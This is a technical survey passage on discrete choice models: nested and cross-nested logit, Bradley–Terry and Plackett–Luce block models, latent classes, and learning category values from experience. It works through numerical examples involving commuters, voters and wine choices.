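Analysts often have one choice per person and pool many people's choices. Tests that work for one person can then fail even if everyone uses the same categories. Sudano illustrates this with an election in which every voter first chooses between two groups, {a, b} and {c}. Suppose 30% vote for a, 30% for b and 40% for c. If c withdraws, a quarter of c's supporters switch to a and the rest to b, giving a 40% and b 60%. The odds between a and b fall from 1 to 2/3, which violates C-Independence even though no voter compared c with a or b individually.

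C-Neutrality still holds when data are pooled. In this population, c is chosen 40% of the time whether it is offered with a, b or both. An analyst with pooled data should therefore not reject a proposed category just because it fails C-Independence.

Sudano also states the converse, that whenever the groups' shares stay fixed in this way, some population with those categories could have produced the data. That can't be right in general, because anyone in such a population who picks a from all three candidates must also pick a when c withdraws. If a got 49% in the three-way race but only 1% against b alone, no such population could have produced those results, even if c's share never changed.

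Fixed shares also don't show that any single person has categories. In the town described earlier, residents' tastes differ and nobody sorts options into categories, but both tests still group the buses together.

### Data that cannot reveal the groups

If choices follow the Luce model exactly, they contain no information about nests. The odds between any two options are the same on every menu, so the similarity test puts everything in one nest. Under Sudano's conditions, there is no non-trivial category, but every set of two or more options that leaves something out is a weak category. A person might choose a nest first and then an item, but if her exponents all equal 1, nobody could tell from her choices. Kovach and Tserenjigmid exclude this case by treating two nests as one whenever the value of each is proportional to the summed weights of its members.

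The menus also have to vary. If everyone faces the same menu, the analyst cannot see how each pair's odds change from one menu to another. Paired comparisons have the same limitation, since each pair appears in only one menu, although a failure of the loop condition can still suggest a nest. Even large and varied menus may not be enough. If the red and blue buses always run together or not at all, the analyst never sees how adding the blue bus affects the odds of red bus against train. In such cases the true nests still have the lowest possible score, apart from noise, but other structures may tie with them. And if the blue bus runs only on rainy days, a change in the odds may be due to the rain.

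When the menu doesn't change, changes in the options' features can partly make up for it. Under IIA, the odds between car and bus shouldn't change when the train gets faster or stops running. In *Learning Structure in Nested Logit Models*, Aboutaleb, Ben-Akiva and Jaillet (2020) search for the nests that best fit the choices while also estimating the effects of features of the options and the people, such as travel times and incomes. They allow nests within nests, but prove that n options never need more than n − 2 nests, which keeps the search manageable. Their algorithm recovered the true structure from simulated data, and they also applied it to a survey of travel choices in Massachusetts.

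Aboutaleb and colleagues argue that the nests and the other features have to be estimated together, because whether IIA holds depends on what the model includes. If some commuters dislike sharing a vehicle and the analyst hasn't measured this, bus and train will look like close substitutes in the pooled data. Once the model accounts for that dislike, the apparent nest may disappear. They therefore criticise a 2016 method by Benson and colleagues, which builds the nests by testing IIA before adding other features. The same concern applies to the similarity test when an analyst pools different people's choices without separating them by such features. It is less of a problem for repeated choices by one person in stable circumstances.

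However, Aboutaleb and colleagues search only among models consistent with utility maximization, which in their setting rules out exponents above 1. If a second bus makes people more willing to travel by bus, their algorithm can't find that nest, but the distance procedure can, because it assumes nothing about how a nest's value depends on its members.

Shortlists would give the analyst more information. Vu (2025), in *Random Collection*, studies data that record a whole set of chosen options, such as everything a customer puts in an online basket. Such data can distinguish a version of nested stochastic choice from random categorization, in which the person draws a category and keeps all its available members. But they can't distinguish random categorization from a one-step version of elimination by aspects, because the two models allow exactly the same probabilities for every set. So even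 an analyst who sees a customer's shortlist may be unable to tell whether she was thinking of the category "Italian restaurants" or looking for places that serve pizza.

### What happens when nests may overlap

A strict partition can seem too rigid, because a drinker may see two red wines as very similar, a red and a white as somewhat similar, and wine and beer as quite different. Kovach and Tserenjigmid allow for these degrees of similarity by putting nests inside larger nests. Adding a beer to the menu leaves the odds of choosing a red wine over a white unchanged, while adding another red changes them. From those two observations, an analyst can infer a "wine" nest that contains separate nests for red and white.

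Some options don't fit even that structure, such as a park-and-ride trip, which is partly a car trip and partly a train trip. Cross-nested logit lets an option belong to several nests, with a share of it allocated to each. Applied researchers use it widely, but Kovach and Tserenjigmid prove that, without restrictions on the nests and exponents, it can reproduce any choice probabilities that give every available option some chance of being chosen.

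The proof shows that the nests need not correspond to meaningful categories. It creates one nest for every possible menu, so three options have seven nests. All nests have the same very large exponent, and the weights are set so that on each menu, the nest made for that menu has a slightly higher value than the others. The exponent magnifies this advantage until nearly all choices go through that nest. The analyst can then set the weights inside it to match the observed shares. The other nests still have a slight influence, but a fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of weights matches the observed shares exactly on all menus at once.

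Cross-nested logit can therefore fit Sudano's three-option example, which no partition could fit. It can also fit a person who chooses tea from menus with an even number of drinks and coffee from the rest, if we allow her occasional mistakes. But the model makes no predictions about menus that the analyst hasn't seen, because it can match the choices from the observed menus together with any choice shares on a new one.

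In practice, researchers choose a few overlapping nests and keep the exponents at 1 or below. These restrictions make the model testable; with exponents at 1 or below, for instance, it must satisfy regularity. But Fosgerau, McFadden and Bierlaire proved earlier that if the nests can be chosen freely, models with these exponents can approximate any random utility model as closely as desired. The limit on the exponents therefore adds almost nothing beyond random utility itself, and most of what the model rules out comes from the researcher's choice of nests.

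Some set of overlapping nests would fit whatever choices travellers made, so a good fit is not evidence that they think in overlapping categories. If a researcher assigns park-and-ride to both a "car" nest and a "train" nest and the model fits, she has learned only that those nests are compatible with the data. She has learned even less if she added nests until the model fitted. A fairer test would be to fix the nests in advance and predict choices from a menu that she didn't use to estimate the model.

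### How wrong nests distort the estimates

Most applied researchers still choose their nests based on what they know about the options. Kovach and Tserenjigmid warn that wrong nests can bias conclusions about which goods are substitutes and make predictions systematically inaccurate. Aboutaleb and colleagues add that the choice of nests affects the other estimates, including those that inform policy. Many studies therefore report results for several sets of nests, but the right one may not be among them if it looks unintuitive.

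The earlier light rail example, where 10% of people in the city take the bus and 10% take rail, shows how large the errors can be. Suppose bus and rail really form a nest with an exponent of 0.5, but the analyst groups the bus with the cars as "road" and leaves rail on its own. She also has data from a bus strike, when rail's share rose to 15%.

Her model can fit both menus perfectly, but only if the road nest has an exponent of about 3.9. The bus passengers switched to the most similar alternative, yet an exponent that high would mean that buses and cars are strong complements and that removing the buses makes people less keen to drive. If she limits the exponent to at most 1, the best fit is the Luce model, which predicts a rail share of only 11% during the strike.

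The error also affects policy forecasts. For the rail improvement described earlier, her model predicts that driving alone and car sharing will together lose 8 percentage points. The true figure is 5.7, so she overstates the benefit to traffic by 40%.

An exponent above 1 can therefore mean either that the options in a nest are complements or that the analyst has grouped the wrong options together. This ambiguity applies to the Australian travel data, in which Kohli and Jedidi found exponents above 1 when they grouped public and private transport. Fit alone doesn't show which explanation is right. In the light rail city, closing the rail line for a few weeks would show which it is. If bus and car shared a nest, the odds between them wouldn't change and the bus would get 11% of trips, whereas with the true nests it would get 15%.

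## Pairwise comparisons and latent classes of items or people

Many data sets contain only choices between two options. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, point out that people often find it far easier to state a preference than to give a calibrated score. Analysts usually fit Bradley–Terry scores to these pairwise choices. If the chooser sorts options into categories, those scores can depend on which pairs the analyst asked about.

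### One commuter, several sets of scores

Suppose a commuter decides between bus and train before he looks at the buses. He picks the comfortable bus over the shabby one 80% of the time, and he picks the train half the time when it is paired with either bus. An analyst observes 100 choices from each pair and fits Bradley–Terry scores, which here are the logarithms of the weights, with the train's score fixed at 0.

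The best-fitting scores make each option's predicted number of wins equal to its actual number. The comfortable bus won 80 + 50 = 130 of its 200 comparisons. The shabby bus has the mirror image of this record, so the two scores must be s and −s, and s must solve

1/(1 + e^(−2s)) + 1/(1 + e^(−s)) = 1.3

The solution is about 0.42. The fit therefore predicts that the comfortable bus beats the shabby one 70% of the time and the train 60% of the time, and both figures are wrong. The scores change again if the analyst leaves out one of the pairs:

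| Pairs compared | Score, comfortable bus | Score, shabby bus | Comfortable beats shabby | Comfortable beats train | Shabby beats train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, equally often | 0.42 | −0.42 | 70% | 60% | 40% |
| Each bus with the train | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The two buses, comfortable bus with train | 0 | −1.39 | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| The two buses, shabby bus with train | 1.39 | 0 | 80% | 80% | 50% |
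| What the commuter actually does | | | 80% | 50% | 50% |

When the data include only two of the three pairs, the model fits the observed choices perfectly, and all of its error is in its prediction for the missing pair. An analyst who never asks the commuter to choose between the buses concludes that the commuter places no value on comfort. An analyst who compares the train only with the shabby bus concludes that the commuter would choose the comfortable bus over the train four times in five.

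Pukdee and colleagues explain why the mix of pairs matters. They prove that the usual way of fitting the model finds the scores whose predictions are closest to the true probabilities, on an average that counts each pair as often as it appears in the data. If p is the true probability for a pair and q the predicted one, the distance between them is

p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If some set of scores matches every pair, all the distances can be zero, so the mix of pairs makes no difference. Otherwise, the most common pairs have the most influence. If the analyst asks about the two buses ten times as often as about the other pairs, the comfortable bus's score rises from 0.42 to 0.65. The model then predicts that the commuter will choose it over the train 66% of the time, although the commuter's actual choices between them haven't changed.

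Pukdee and colleagues also state when the model is correct. There must be a positive number h for each option such that, for every pair in the data,

(how often y beats z) / (how often z beats y) = h(y) / h(z)

The commuter's choices violate this condition. The ratio is 1 for each bus against the train, so both buses would need the same h, but the ratio is 4 for the comfortable bus against the shabby one. The loop test detects the same problem, with products of 0.20 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. With about 60 comparisons of each pair, a standard statistical test would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the violation.

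Drawing the winner of each comparison from one distribution and the loser independently from another also guarantees the condition, so the Bradley–Terry model holds. An option's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. Developers of reward models can arrange this by pairing answers from a good source with answers from a bad one. But the developer then decides which answer wins, so a perfect fit is not evidence about how people choose.

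### Blocks of equally strong items

A model can group items instead of giving each one its own score. Santi and Friel (2025), in *The Bradley-Terry Stochastic Block Model*, divide items into blocks and give every item in a block the same strength. Each item then has an even chance of beating any other in its block, and the model ranks the blocks instead of the items. This is meant to avoid interpreting small differences that the data can't support. Santi and Friel applied the model to 23 seasons of men's professional tennis, with 105 players in each, and found three or four blocks in most seasons. The top block was small from the mid-2000s to 2018 and has grown since. They report that the model predicted results better than the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

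These blocks are latent classes of items, but they are not categories in the sense used so far. If the commuter's two buses share a block, the model has to predict an even split between them, and its best fit is then an even split for every pair. It fits better with the train and the comfortable bus in one block, because it can then predict that the shabby bus loses to each of them 65% of the time. The grouping that matches the commuter's real category fits worst of the three ways to form two blocks. With plenty of data, the model would put each option in a separate block. If the buses differ only in colour, all three options tie in pairs, so the model puts them all in one block.

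A category like the commuter's can instead be recognized by its members' equal records against items outside it. Santi and Friel mention a 2021 model by Hsiao and Wang that is closer to this, applying the Bradley–Terry model within each group and treating comparisons between groups as noise. That model would describe the commuter well, but not someone who takes the train 70% of the time whichever bus is running.

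### Grouping the items and the people who rank them

Complete or partial rankings contain more information than pairs. Santi, Friel and Vitelli (2026), in *Bayesian Plackett–Luce latent block models for ranked data*, use rankings to simultaneously group items and the people who rank them. They start from the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of Luce choices in which the person picks a favourite from all the items, then a second from those that remain, and so on.

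In the latent block model, each person belongs to a cluster and each item to a block. Write λ(c, k) for the strength that people in cluster c give to items in block k. The probability of a ranking by someone in cluster c is

product over positions t of: λ(c, block of the item in position t) / (sum of λ(c, block of j) over every item j not yet ranked)

The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all people. For example, if films A and B belong to a block with strength 2, and films C and D to a block with strength 1, the ranking A, C, B, D has probability 2/6 × 1/4 × 2/3 × 1 = 1/18. The strengths of the blocks can differ between clusters of people, but each block has the same members in every cluster. Within each cluster the model is still a Luce model, so the blocks produce no similarity effect.

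The analyst doesn't need to fix the number of blocks in advance. The model begins with a rule for how items would form blocks before anyone has seen the rankings. If n items already occupy K blocks, the next item has these probabilities:

- joining an existing block with m members: (m + 1)(n − K + γ) / (n(n + γ))
- starting a new block: K(K − γ) / (n(n + γ))

The parameter γ lies between 0 and 1, and higher values make fewer blocks more likely. If γ is 0.5 and ten items are in blocks of seven and three, the next item has a 65% chance of joining the larger block, a 32% chance of joining the smaller one and a 3% chance of starting a new one.

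A computer program goes through the items many times. For each item, it multiplies each of these probabilities by how well the rankings would fit if the item were in that block, then draws a block at random in proportion to the products. It also tries splitting and merging whole blocks. If 87% of the rounds end with the same number of blocks, the estimated probability of that number is 87%. The program finds the clusters of people in the same way.

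Santi and colleagues tested this on simulated rankings of 160 items by 120 people, with three clusters and four blocks of equal size. They measured recovery on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. When the groups differed moderately, average recovery was 0.78 if each person ranked 16 items and 0.99 if each ranked 64. These averages exclude data sets where two searches from different starting points disagreed. When the groups differed only slightly and each person ranked 16 items, the searches agreed for only 1 of 16 data sets, some of which had groups of unequal size.

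Their real data are gene rankings, not human choices. For each of 2,617 tumour samples, they ranked 1,247 genes by activity and kept the top 500. The model found 19 clusters of samples, which mostly matched the organ the tumour came from, and 259 blocks of genes. It fitted better than a model without gene blocks, with a third as many strengths (4,921 compared with 14,964). The comparison concerned new rankings from the same samples, so it doesn't show that the model would predict better for new tumours.

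The model found many blocks even though the researchers set γ for the genes at 0.99, which gives a single block a prior probability of 99%. With 1.3 million ranked positions, the model can separate genes whose strengths differ only a little, and the typical block had four genes. The number of blocks therefore probably depends on the amount of data as well as on how many kinds of item exist. The same model might find three blocks of films in a small survey and thirty in a large one.

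### Blocks in order, without a single scale

Santi, Friel and De Blasi (2026), in *Ordering Stochastic Block Models via prior transitivity*, drop the assumption that one scale of strength explains every comparison. Each pair of blocks gets its own probability ρ, so if items i and j from those blocks meet N times, the probability that i wins exactly A of the meetings is

(number of ways to pick A meetings out of N) × ρ^A × (1 − ρ)^(N − A)

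The model requires only that the blocks fit some order in which a higher block wins at least half its meetings with any lower one. In a stricter version, ρ depends on how many places apart the blocks are and can't fall as that distance grows. Members of the same block still win half their meetings with each other. Fitting the model also involves estimating the number of blocks and, because position matters, choosing where in the order to insert each new one.

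The stricter version can match all of the commuter's pairwise choices exactly. It ranks the comfortable bus first, the train second and the shabby bus third, with even odds between neighbours and an 80% chance of choosing the comfortable bus over the shabby one. This ranking places the train between the two buses, even though the commuter puts both buses in the same category.

Santi and colleagues compared the two ordered versions with a similar model that imposes no order. In the table, an interaction goes against the order if the member of the lower block wins it, and the ordered column uses whichever ordered version predicted better:

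| Network | Members | Better predictions | Against the order, ordered model | Against the order, unordered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance among bighorn sheep | 28 | Ordered | 2.2% | 7.5% |
| Dominance among spotted hyenas | 35 | Ordered | 11.4% | 10.4% |
| Dominance among mountain goats | 45 | Ordered | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Citations between statistics journals | 47 | Unordered | 29.6% | 31.5% |
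| Dominance among macaques | 62 | Unordered | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| Friendship nominations at a high school | 70 | Ordered | 18.8% | 46.1% |

For the journals and the macaques, the unordered model's lead over the better ordered version was within two standard errors. The macaques' hierarchy is so clear that the unordered model recovers it without assuming an order. Santi and colleagues conclude that the journals' citations don't follow a consistent order, even though the journals differ in prestige. In simulated networks where groups beat each other in a cycle, the ordered versions failed and the unordered model recovered the groups perfectly. An analyst who assumes an order should therefore also fit a model without one.

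### Latent classes of people

The groups may also lie among the choosers. The latent-class logit assumes that the population contains a few latent classes of people, each with its own Luce weights. If class c makes up a share π_c of the population and gives option a the weight w_c(a), then

p(a, A) = sum over classes c of π_c × [w_c(a) / (sum of w_c(b) over every b in A)]

Expectation–maximization starts from a guess, then alternates between using the classes' weights to work out who probably belongs to each class and using those probable memberships to estimate the weights. Suppose three commuters each choose between train and bus five times, and take the train four times, three times and once. The analyst guesses that half of the population takes the train 80% of the time and the other half 30%.

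1. Expectation: she calculates how likely each commuter is to belong to each class. Four train trips and one bus trip have a probability of 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.082 in the first class and 0.3⁴ × 0.7 = 0.006 in the second. The first commuter therefore belongs to the first class with probability 94%. For the other two, the figures are 61% and 2%.
2. Maximization: she counts the commuters as 0.94, 0.61 and 0.02 of a member of the first class and estimates everything again. The first class now makes up 52% of the population and takes the train 72% of the time. The second class takes it 34% of the time.

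The analyst repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. With more than two options, the second step fits a Luce model to each class, using the fractional memberships as weights. A round never makes the observed choices less probable under the model, but the procedure can stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones without being the best overall. Analysts therefore usually run it from several starting points.

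Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, model pairwise data in which each class of users has its own Bradley–Terry scores. For each user and item, they subtract the number of comparisons the item lost from the number it won. With 100 items, this reduces 4,950 possible comparisons per user, most of them missing, to 100 numbers. They then group users with similar net wins and estimate one set of scores per group. For m items, n users and r classes, they prove that the scores are accurate for most users once each class supplies roughly r × max(m, n) × log m × (log n)² comparisons. Placing a few users in the wrong group has little effect on the estimated scores.

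Net wins are a good summary for people who follow the Bradley–Terry model, but they don't show whether someone chooses by category. The commuter who first chooses between bus and train has the same expected net wins as an ordinary chooser with scores of 0.42, −0.42 and 0. The method would put both in the same class, although the commuter takes the comfortable bus over the train half the time and the ordinary chooser does so 60% of the time.

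### Inferring the mix of people from totals

Often the analyst sees only totals, such as the share of trips by each mode of transport. Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Behavioral Types*, ask when totals reveal how many people of each type there are. If type t chooses option k with probability M(k, t) and makes up a share π_t of the population, then

p(k) = sum over types t of M(k, t) × π_t

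Their condition is that the analyst can match each type with a different option that people of that type sometimes choose, so there must be at least as many options as types. If such a matching exists, different mixes of types produce different totals for almost all values of the probabilities in M. Otherwise, some other mix always produces the same totals.

The analyst can check the condition if she knows which options each type might choose, for example that vegans never order meat. She also needs the probability of each choice to calculate each type's share of the population from a single set of totals. Suppose a town contains people who always take the train and people who sometimes take the bus. We can match the first type with the train and the second with the bus, so the condition holds. If the train gets 70% of all trips and the flexible people take it half the time, then 40% of the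 town always takes the train. If the flexible people take it only a quarter of the time, then 60% of the town always takes the train.

The word "almost" matters too. Take the earlier town where some residents always take the train (train lovers) and the rest take either bus at random (bus lovers). Now add sorters, who pick train or bus with equal probability before looking at the colours. We can match these three types with the train, the red bus and the blue bus, so the condition holds. But the sorters' probabilities (50% train, 25% for each bus) are the average of the other two types' probabilities. An analyst can therefore replace any group of sorters with a group of the same size, half train lovers and half bus lovers, without changing the totals. Totals of 50, 25 and 25 could come from a town with only sorters, no sorters, or any proportion in between. Totals from smaller menus don't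 help, because the sorters' probabilities are the average of the other two types' there as well.

### A similarity effect without categories

A mixed population can look as if it sorts even when tastes are less extreme than this. Suppose half the residents prefer trains, half prefer buses, and everyone follows the Luce model. For example, the train lovers might give the train a weight of 4 and each bus a weight of 1, while the bus lovers do the reverse.

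With only the red bus running, the train gets 80% of the trips made by train lovers and 20% of those made by bus lovers, or half of all trips. When the blue bus starts running, the train lovers take the train 67% of the time and the bus lovers 11% of the time, so its overall share falls to 39%. The red bus's share falls further, from 50% to 31%. This is the similarity effect, which occurs because most of the people who choose the blue bus were already travelling by bus.

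The effect grows with the strength of people's tastes:

| Weight of the preferred mode against the other | Train's share, one bus | Train's share, two buses | Each bus's share, two buses | Nested logit exponent that fits the totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 33% | 33% | 1 |
| 4 to 1 | 50% | 39% | 31% | 0.65 |
| 9 to 1 | 50% | 44% | 28% | 0.37 |
| 99 to 1 | 50% | 49% | 25% | 0.04 |

In each case, a nested logit with one bus nest matches the totals on every menu. An analyst could report an exponent of 0.37 and conclude that commuters group the buses together, although no resident does.

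A town of people with different preferences can produce the same pairwise choices as the commuter with the comfortable and shabby buses. Suppose every resident gives the comfortable bus four times the weight of the shabby one, while half of them give the train an enormous weight and the other half give it almost none. Residents then choose the comfortable bus over the shabby one 80% of the time, and the train over either bus half the time. Each resident's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, but the pooled choices don't. A resident who takes the train over the shabby bus prefers the train to that bus, whereas the commuter who chose "train" over "bus" never considered how shabby the bus was.

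### Which populations look like one person with categories

Sudano instead asks which populations would produce the choices of someone who picks a category and then an item. Each person in her populations has a fixed rule for picking a category from those present and, for each category, a fixed rule for picking one of its available items. With two buses and a train, there are four kinds of people, because each favours either bus or train and either the comfortable or the shabby bus. Sudano proves that for any choice probabilities that fit her model, some population of this sort reproduces them.

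For our commuter, the shares in the middle column do this. In the right-hand column, half the people still favour the bus and 80% still favour comfort, but the two tastes are linked:

| Kind of person | Independent tastes | Linked tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Bus, comfortable | 40% | 30% |
| Bus, shabby | 10% | 20% |
| Train, comfortable | 40% | 50% |
| Train, shabby | 10% | 0% |

When only the buses run, the comfortable bus gets 80% of trips in both populations. When the train also runs, the odds of choosing the comfortable bus over the shabby one stay at 4 to 1 in the first population but fall to 1.5 to 1 in the second, because everyone who switches to the train in that population cares about comfort. The second population therefore violates C-Independence, as the voters in the earlier election did.

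To exclude such cases, Sudano requires all the rules to be independent of one another across people. The share of each kind of person must equal the share with its rule for groups multiplied by the share with each of its rules for items. This condition is slightly stronger than necessary. If there were also two trains, a taste for comfortable buses could be correlated with a taste for fast trains, provided neither was linked to the choice between bus and train. One choice from a menu can't reveal both tastes, so the correlation wouldn't show in people's choices.

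Each of the four kinds of people could make the same choices without grouping the options, by following a fixed ranking that puts both buses above the train or both below it.

### What repeated choices by one person would settle

Repeated observations of the same people can separate some of these cases. Kops and colleagues find that such observations can reveal both the share of each type and how each type chooses. In the town of train lovers, bus lovers and sorters, the analyst could watch everyone choose twice between the train and the red bus. Train lovers and bus lovers never switch, while sorters who decide afresh each day switch half the time. If 20% of residents switch, 40% are sorters.

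This calculation depends on knowing that there are only these three types. In the town where people's weights are 4 to 1, nobody sorts but 32% of residents would switch, so an analyst using the same calculation would conclude that 64% were sorters.

A better test adds the blue bus and compares each person's choices before and after. A train lover with weights of 4 to 1 takes the train 80% of the time before and 67% after. Someone who likes trains just as much, but chooses between train and bus first, stays at 80%. Detecting this difference reliably in one person takes about 170 choices from each menu. The analyst could ask each person for fewer choices by grouping people according to their choices between the train and the red bus, then pooling new choices from both menus within each group. She needs new choices because some people land in the train group partly by luck and will take the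 train less often next time. Wu and colleagues likewise split their data, using one sample to group people and another to estimate their scores.

Pairwise comparisons by one person can also help if the members of the category are unequal. The commuter with the comfortable and shabby buses fails the loop test on his own choices, while every resident of the mixed town with the same totals passes it. About 60 comparisons of each pair by one person would usually distinguish the two cases, so this test requires roughly half as many choices as adding the blue bus.

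Even a complete record of one person's choices can't rule out a ranking that changes from day to day. As Kops and colleagues note, a type can be a temporary state of one person rather than a kind of person. Asking for the same choice many times can also change the answers. People may remember what they said before, and commuters learn something about the bus or train they took from every real journey.

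## When the value of a category is learned from experience

Commuters may learn from each journey about "the bus" in general rather than the particular bus they took. Jehiel and Satpathy study what this kind of learning leads to. Their learner, Alice, has moved to Paris and often orders wine in restaurants. She can't keep track of every bottle, so she sorts wines into fixed categories, such as Bordeaux and Chianti, and remembers one value for each category.

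### One running average per category

They call the process Coarse Q-learning, after a standard machine-learning method that keeps a running estimate of what each action pays. At each dinner, Alice goes through three steps:

1. She picks one of the categories on the menu by the Luce formula, in which category s has the weight e^(β × v(s)) and v(s) is her current value for it.
2. She picks one of the available wines in that category, each with equal probability.
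3. She drinks it, receives a payoff r, and moves the category's value towards that payoff:
   new v(s) = v(s) + (r − v(s)) / (κ + N + 1)

β is her sensitivity to the values. When β is zero she ignores them, and when it is very large she almost always takes the category she values most. N is the number of times she has chosen the category before, and κ is the number of experiences her initial guess counts for. Suppose she guesses 0.5 for Bordeaux, with κ = 1. A first bottle worth 1 raises the value to 0.75, and a second worth 0.6 lowers it to 0.70, which is the average of 0.5, 1 and 0.6.

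As long as Alice's values stay the same, she fits Sudano's model, in which people choose a category before looking inside it. A better bottle can draw her to its category only after she has drunk it.

If every wine had its own category, Alice would eventually learn what each one is worth. *Learning to Play Games in Extensive Form by Valuation* reached a similar conclusion for players who keep a separate value for every move in a game, and suggested grouping similar moves to keep the task manageable. But grouping can change what people end up choosing.

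### Two wines and no lasting favourite

This version of the paper's wine example uses different numbers. A quarter of the restaurants serve only Bordeaux, a quarter serve only Chianti, and half serve both. The restaurants that serve only one of the wines choose their bottles well, so a bottle there is always worth 1. In the restaurants that serve both, the Bordeaux is always worth 0.6 and the Chianti 0.4.

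Suppose Alice is very sensitive and ranks Bordeaux first. She drinks it in every mixed restaurant, so two of every three bottles of Bordeaux she drinks are worth 0.6 and the third is worth 1, an average of 0.73. She now drinks Chianti only at specialists, so its average rises to 1 and the ranking reverses. Once she ranks Chianti first, its average falls to 0.6 while that of Bordeaux rises to 1, so the ranking reverses again.

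Write q for the share of mixed restaurants in which she orders Bordeaux. Her long-run values are then

v(Bordeaux) = (1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × q × 0.6) / (1/4 + q/2)

v(Chianti) = (1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × (1 − q) × 0.4) / (1/4 + (1 − q)/2)

The two values are equal when q² + 1.5q − 1.5 = 0, which gives q = 0.686 and a value of 0.77. Whenever Alice orders more Bordeaux than this, its value falls below Chianti's and she returns to Chianti. The learned value of 0.77 is higher than the average quality of either category over all the menus that include it, which is 0.73 for Bordeaux and 0.60 for Chianti.

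The mixture doesn't come from carelessness. The table compares Alice with someone who has the same sensitivity but knows what the two bottles in front of her are worth:

| Sensitivity β | Alice's value for Bordeaux | Alice's value for Chianti | Alice orders Bordeaux | Someone who knows the bottles orders Bordeaux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 60% | 83% |
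| 30 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 65% | 99.8% |
| Very large | 0.77 | 0.77 | 69% | 100% |

As sensitivity grows, the informed person stops making mistakes, but Alice's values move closer together and she keeps ordering the worse wine in 31% of the mixed restaurants.

### Indifference, several rankings, or endless cycling

The outcome depends on how the specialists' wines compare with the others. Keep everything else in the example fixed and let Alice be very sensitive:

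| Worth of either wine at a specialist | Share of Bordeaux in mixed restaurants |
|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 0% or 100%, depending on her early experiences |
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | 100% |
| 0.7 | 87% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 57% |

When the specialists serve poor wine, Alice keeps whichever favourite she has. If their wine is worth 0 and she prefers Chianti, she orders Chianti in the mixed restaurants, which raises its average to 0.27. She drinks Bordeaux only at the specialists, so she never discovers that she would like it better in the mixed restaurants.

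Jehiel and Satpathy prove general versions of both results. They assume that each category is sometimes the only one on the menu, and that shared menus link all the categories, directly or through others. If the payoffs from categories that appear alone are high enough, learning leads to the same values from any starting point, and a very sensitive learner ends up indifferent between at least two categories and keeps choosing both. Small changes to the payoffs alter how often the learner chooses each one, but it still chooses both. If the payoffs are low enough and every pair of categories sometimes makes up a whole menu, there are at least as many stable rankings as categories, with a different category last in each.

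With two categories, values always settle down. With three, they may never do so. Suppose the menus are Alsace and Bordeaux, Bordeaux and Chianti, and Chianti alone, all equally common. Bordeaux is good where it competes with Alsace but poor where it competes with Chianti. Chianti is good beside Bordeaux but poor alone. A very sensitive Alice can then go round in circles:

1. She favours Alsace, misses the good Bordeaux served beside it, and lowers her opinion of Bordeaux.
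2. She therefore orders Chianti instead of Bordeaux where those two compete. Chianti is good there, so its value rises.
3. She now avoids the poor Bordeaux too. The little Bordeaux she still drinks is mostly good, and its value recovers.
4. She returns to Bordeaux and meets the poor bottles again. Its value falls and Alsace takes over.

Jehiel and Satpathy prove that for some payoffs of this kind, and for all payoffs close enough to them, neither her values nor her choice probabilities converge. She updates as Bayes' rule prescribes for someone who wrongly believes that every Bordeaux she drinks is a draw from one fixed bell curve, so she becomes more certain of estimates that keep moving. The cycles also get longer, because each new bottle changes her average less as the number of bottles grows. An analyst who watches her for a few months late in her life could easily mistake one phase of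 a cycle for a settled taste.

### What the categories cost and what the learning costs

Alice's losses could come from having only two categories or from the way she values them. To separate these causes, Jehiel and Satpathy compare her with an informed chooser who knows every payoff. This chooser uses the same categories and must also give each one a single score for all menus, but can set the scores freely.

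In the wine example, this person ranks Bordeaux first and averages 0.80 per dinner, while Alice averages 0.77. Choosing by category doesn't lower the best possible average here, since even someone who knew every bottle could do no better than 0.80, so Alice's whole loss comes from learning the categories' values from experience.

One might hope to fix this with a cleverer average, for example by giving less weight to bottles from specialists. That can work for two wines, but not in general. Take two equally common menus:

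| Menu | Payoffs | Informed chooser picks | Alice ends up picking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | A 0.6, C 1 | C | A |
| B and C | B 0.4, C 0 | B | B |
| Average payoff | | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The informed chooser ranks B above C and C above A. But A always yields 0.6 and B always yields 0.4, so anyone who scores categories by their past payoffs will score A above B, however she weights those payoffs. C's score then can't be both below B's and above A's, as the informed ranking requires. The paper proves that every learning rule that correctly values constant payoffs, and applies the same scores and the same choice rule to all menus, has a long-run payoff of at most 0.5 here.

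Alice could avoid this problem by keeping a separate value for each category on each menu. With ten categories, she could need 5,120 values instead of ten, and she would update most of them very rarely.

The informed chooser ranks B above A, although A is always worth more, because a good ranking of categories must reflect what each one competes with. Her choices are the best her categories allow, but an analyst who infers the categories' worth from those choices will get the order wrong.

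### What a steady 69:31 split measures

Alice values Bordeaux and Chianti equally as categories, and the Bordeaux in front of her is better every time. An analyst who watches her in mixed restaurants for years will see her order Bordeaux 69% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then gives Bordeaux about 2.2 times the weight of Chianti. This ratio looks like a stable, moderate preference, but it measures neither how she values the categories nor the quality of the wines.

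The fitted weight partly reflects the restaurants where Alice had no choice. In the table above, raising the specialists' quality from 0.7 to 2 reduces the weight from 6.5 to 1.3, even though the wines in the mixed restaurants stay the same. If only the Chianti specialists improve, from 1 to 1.4, Alice will order Bordeaux in 35% of the mixed restaurants, and the fitted model will rank the worse wine first. How often each menu occurs also matters. If 90% of restaurants serve both wines and the specialists are still worth 1, Bordeaux's share rises to 91%.

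Reading the split as indifference would also be a mistake. It would describe Alice's values correctly, but it would wrongly imply that she loses nothing by switching between the wines. She loses 0.2 each time she chooses Chianti in a mixed restaurant. To infer what she would want if she knew the bottles, the analyst needs to know how much she enjoyed each one, or at least which menus she faced in the past.

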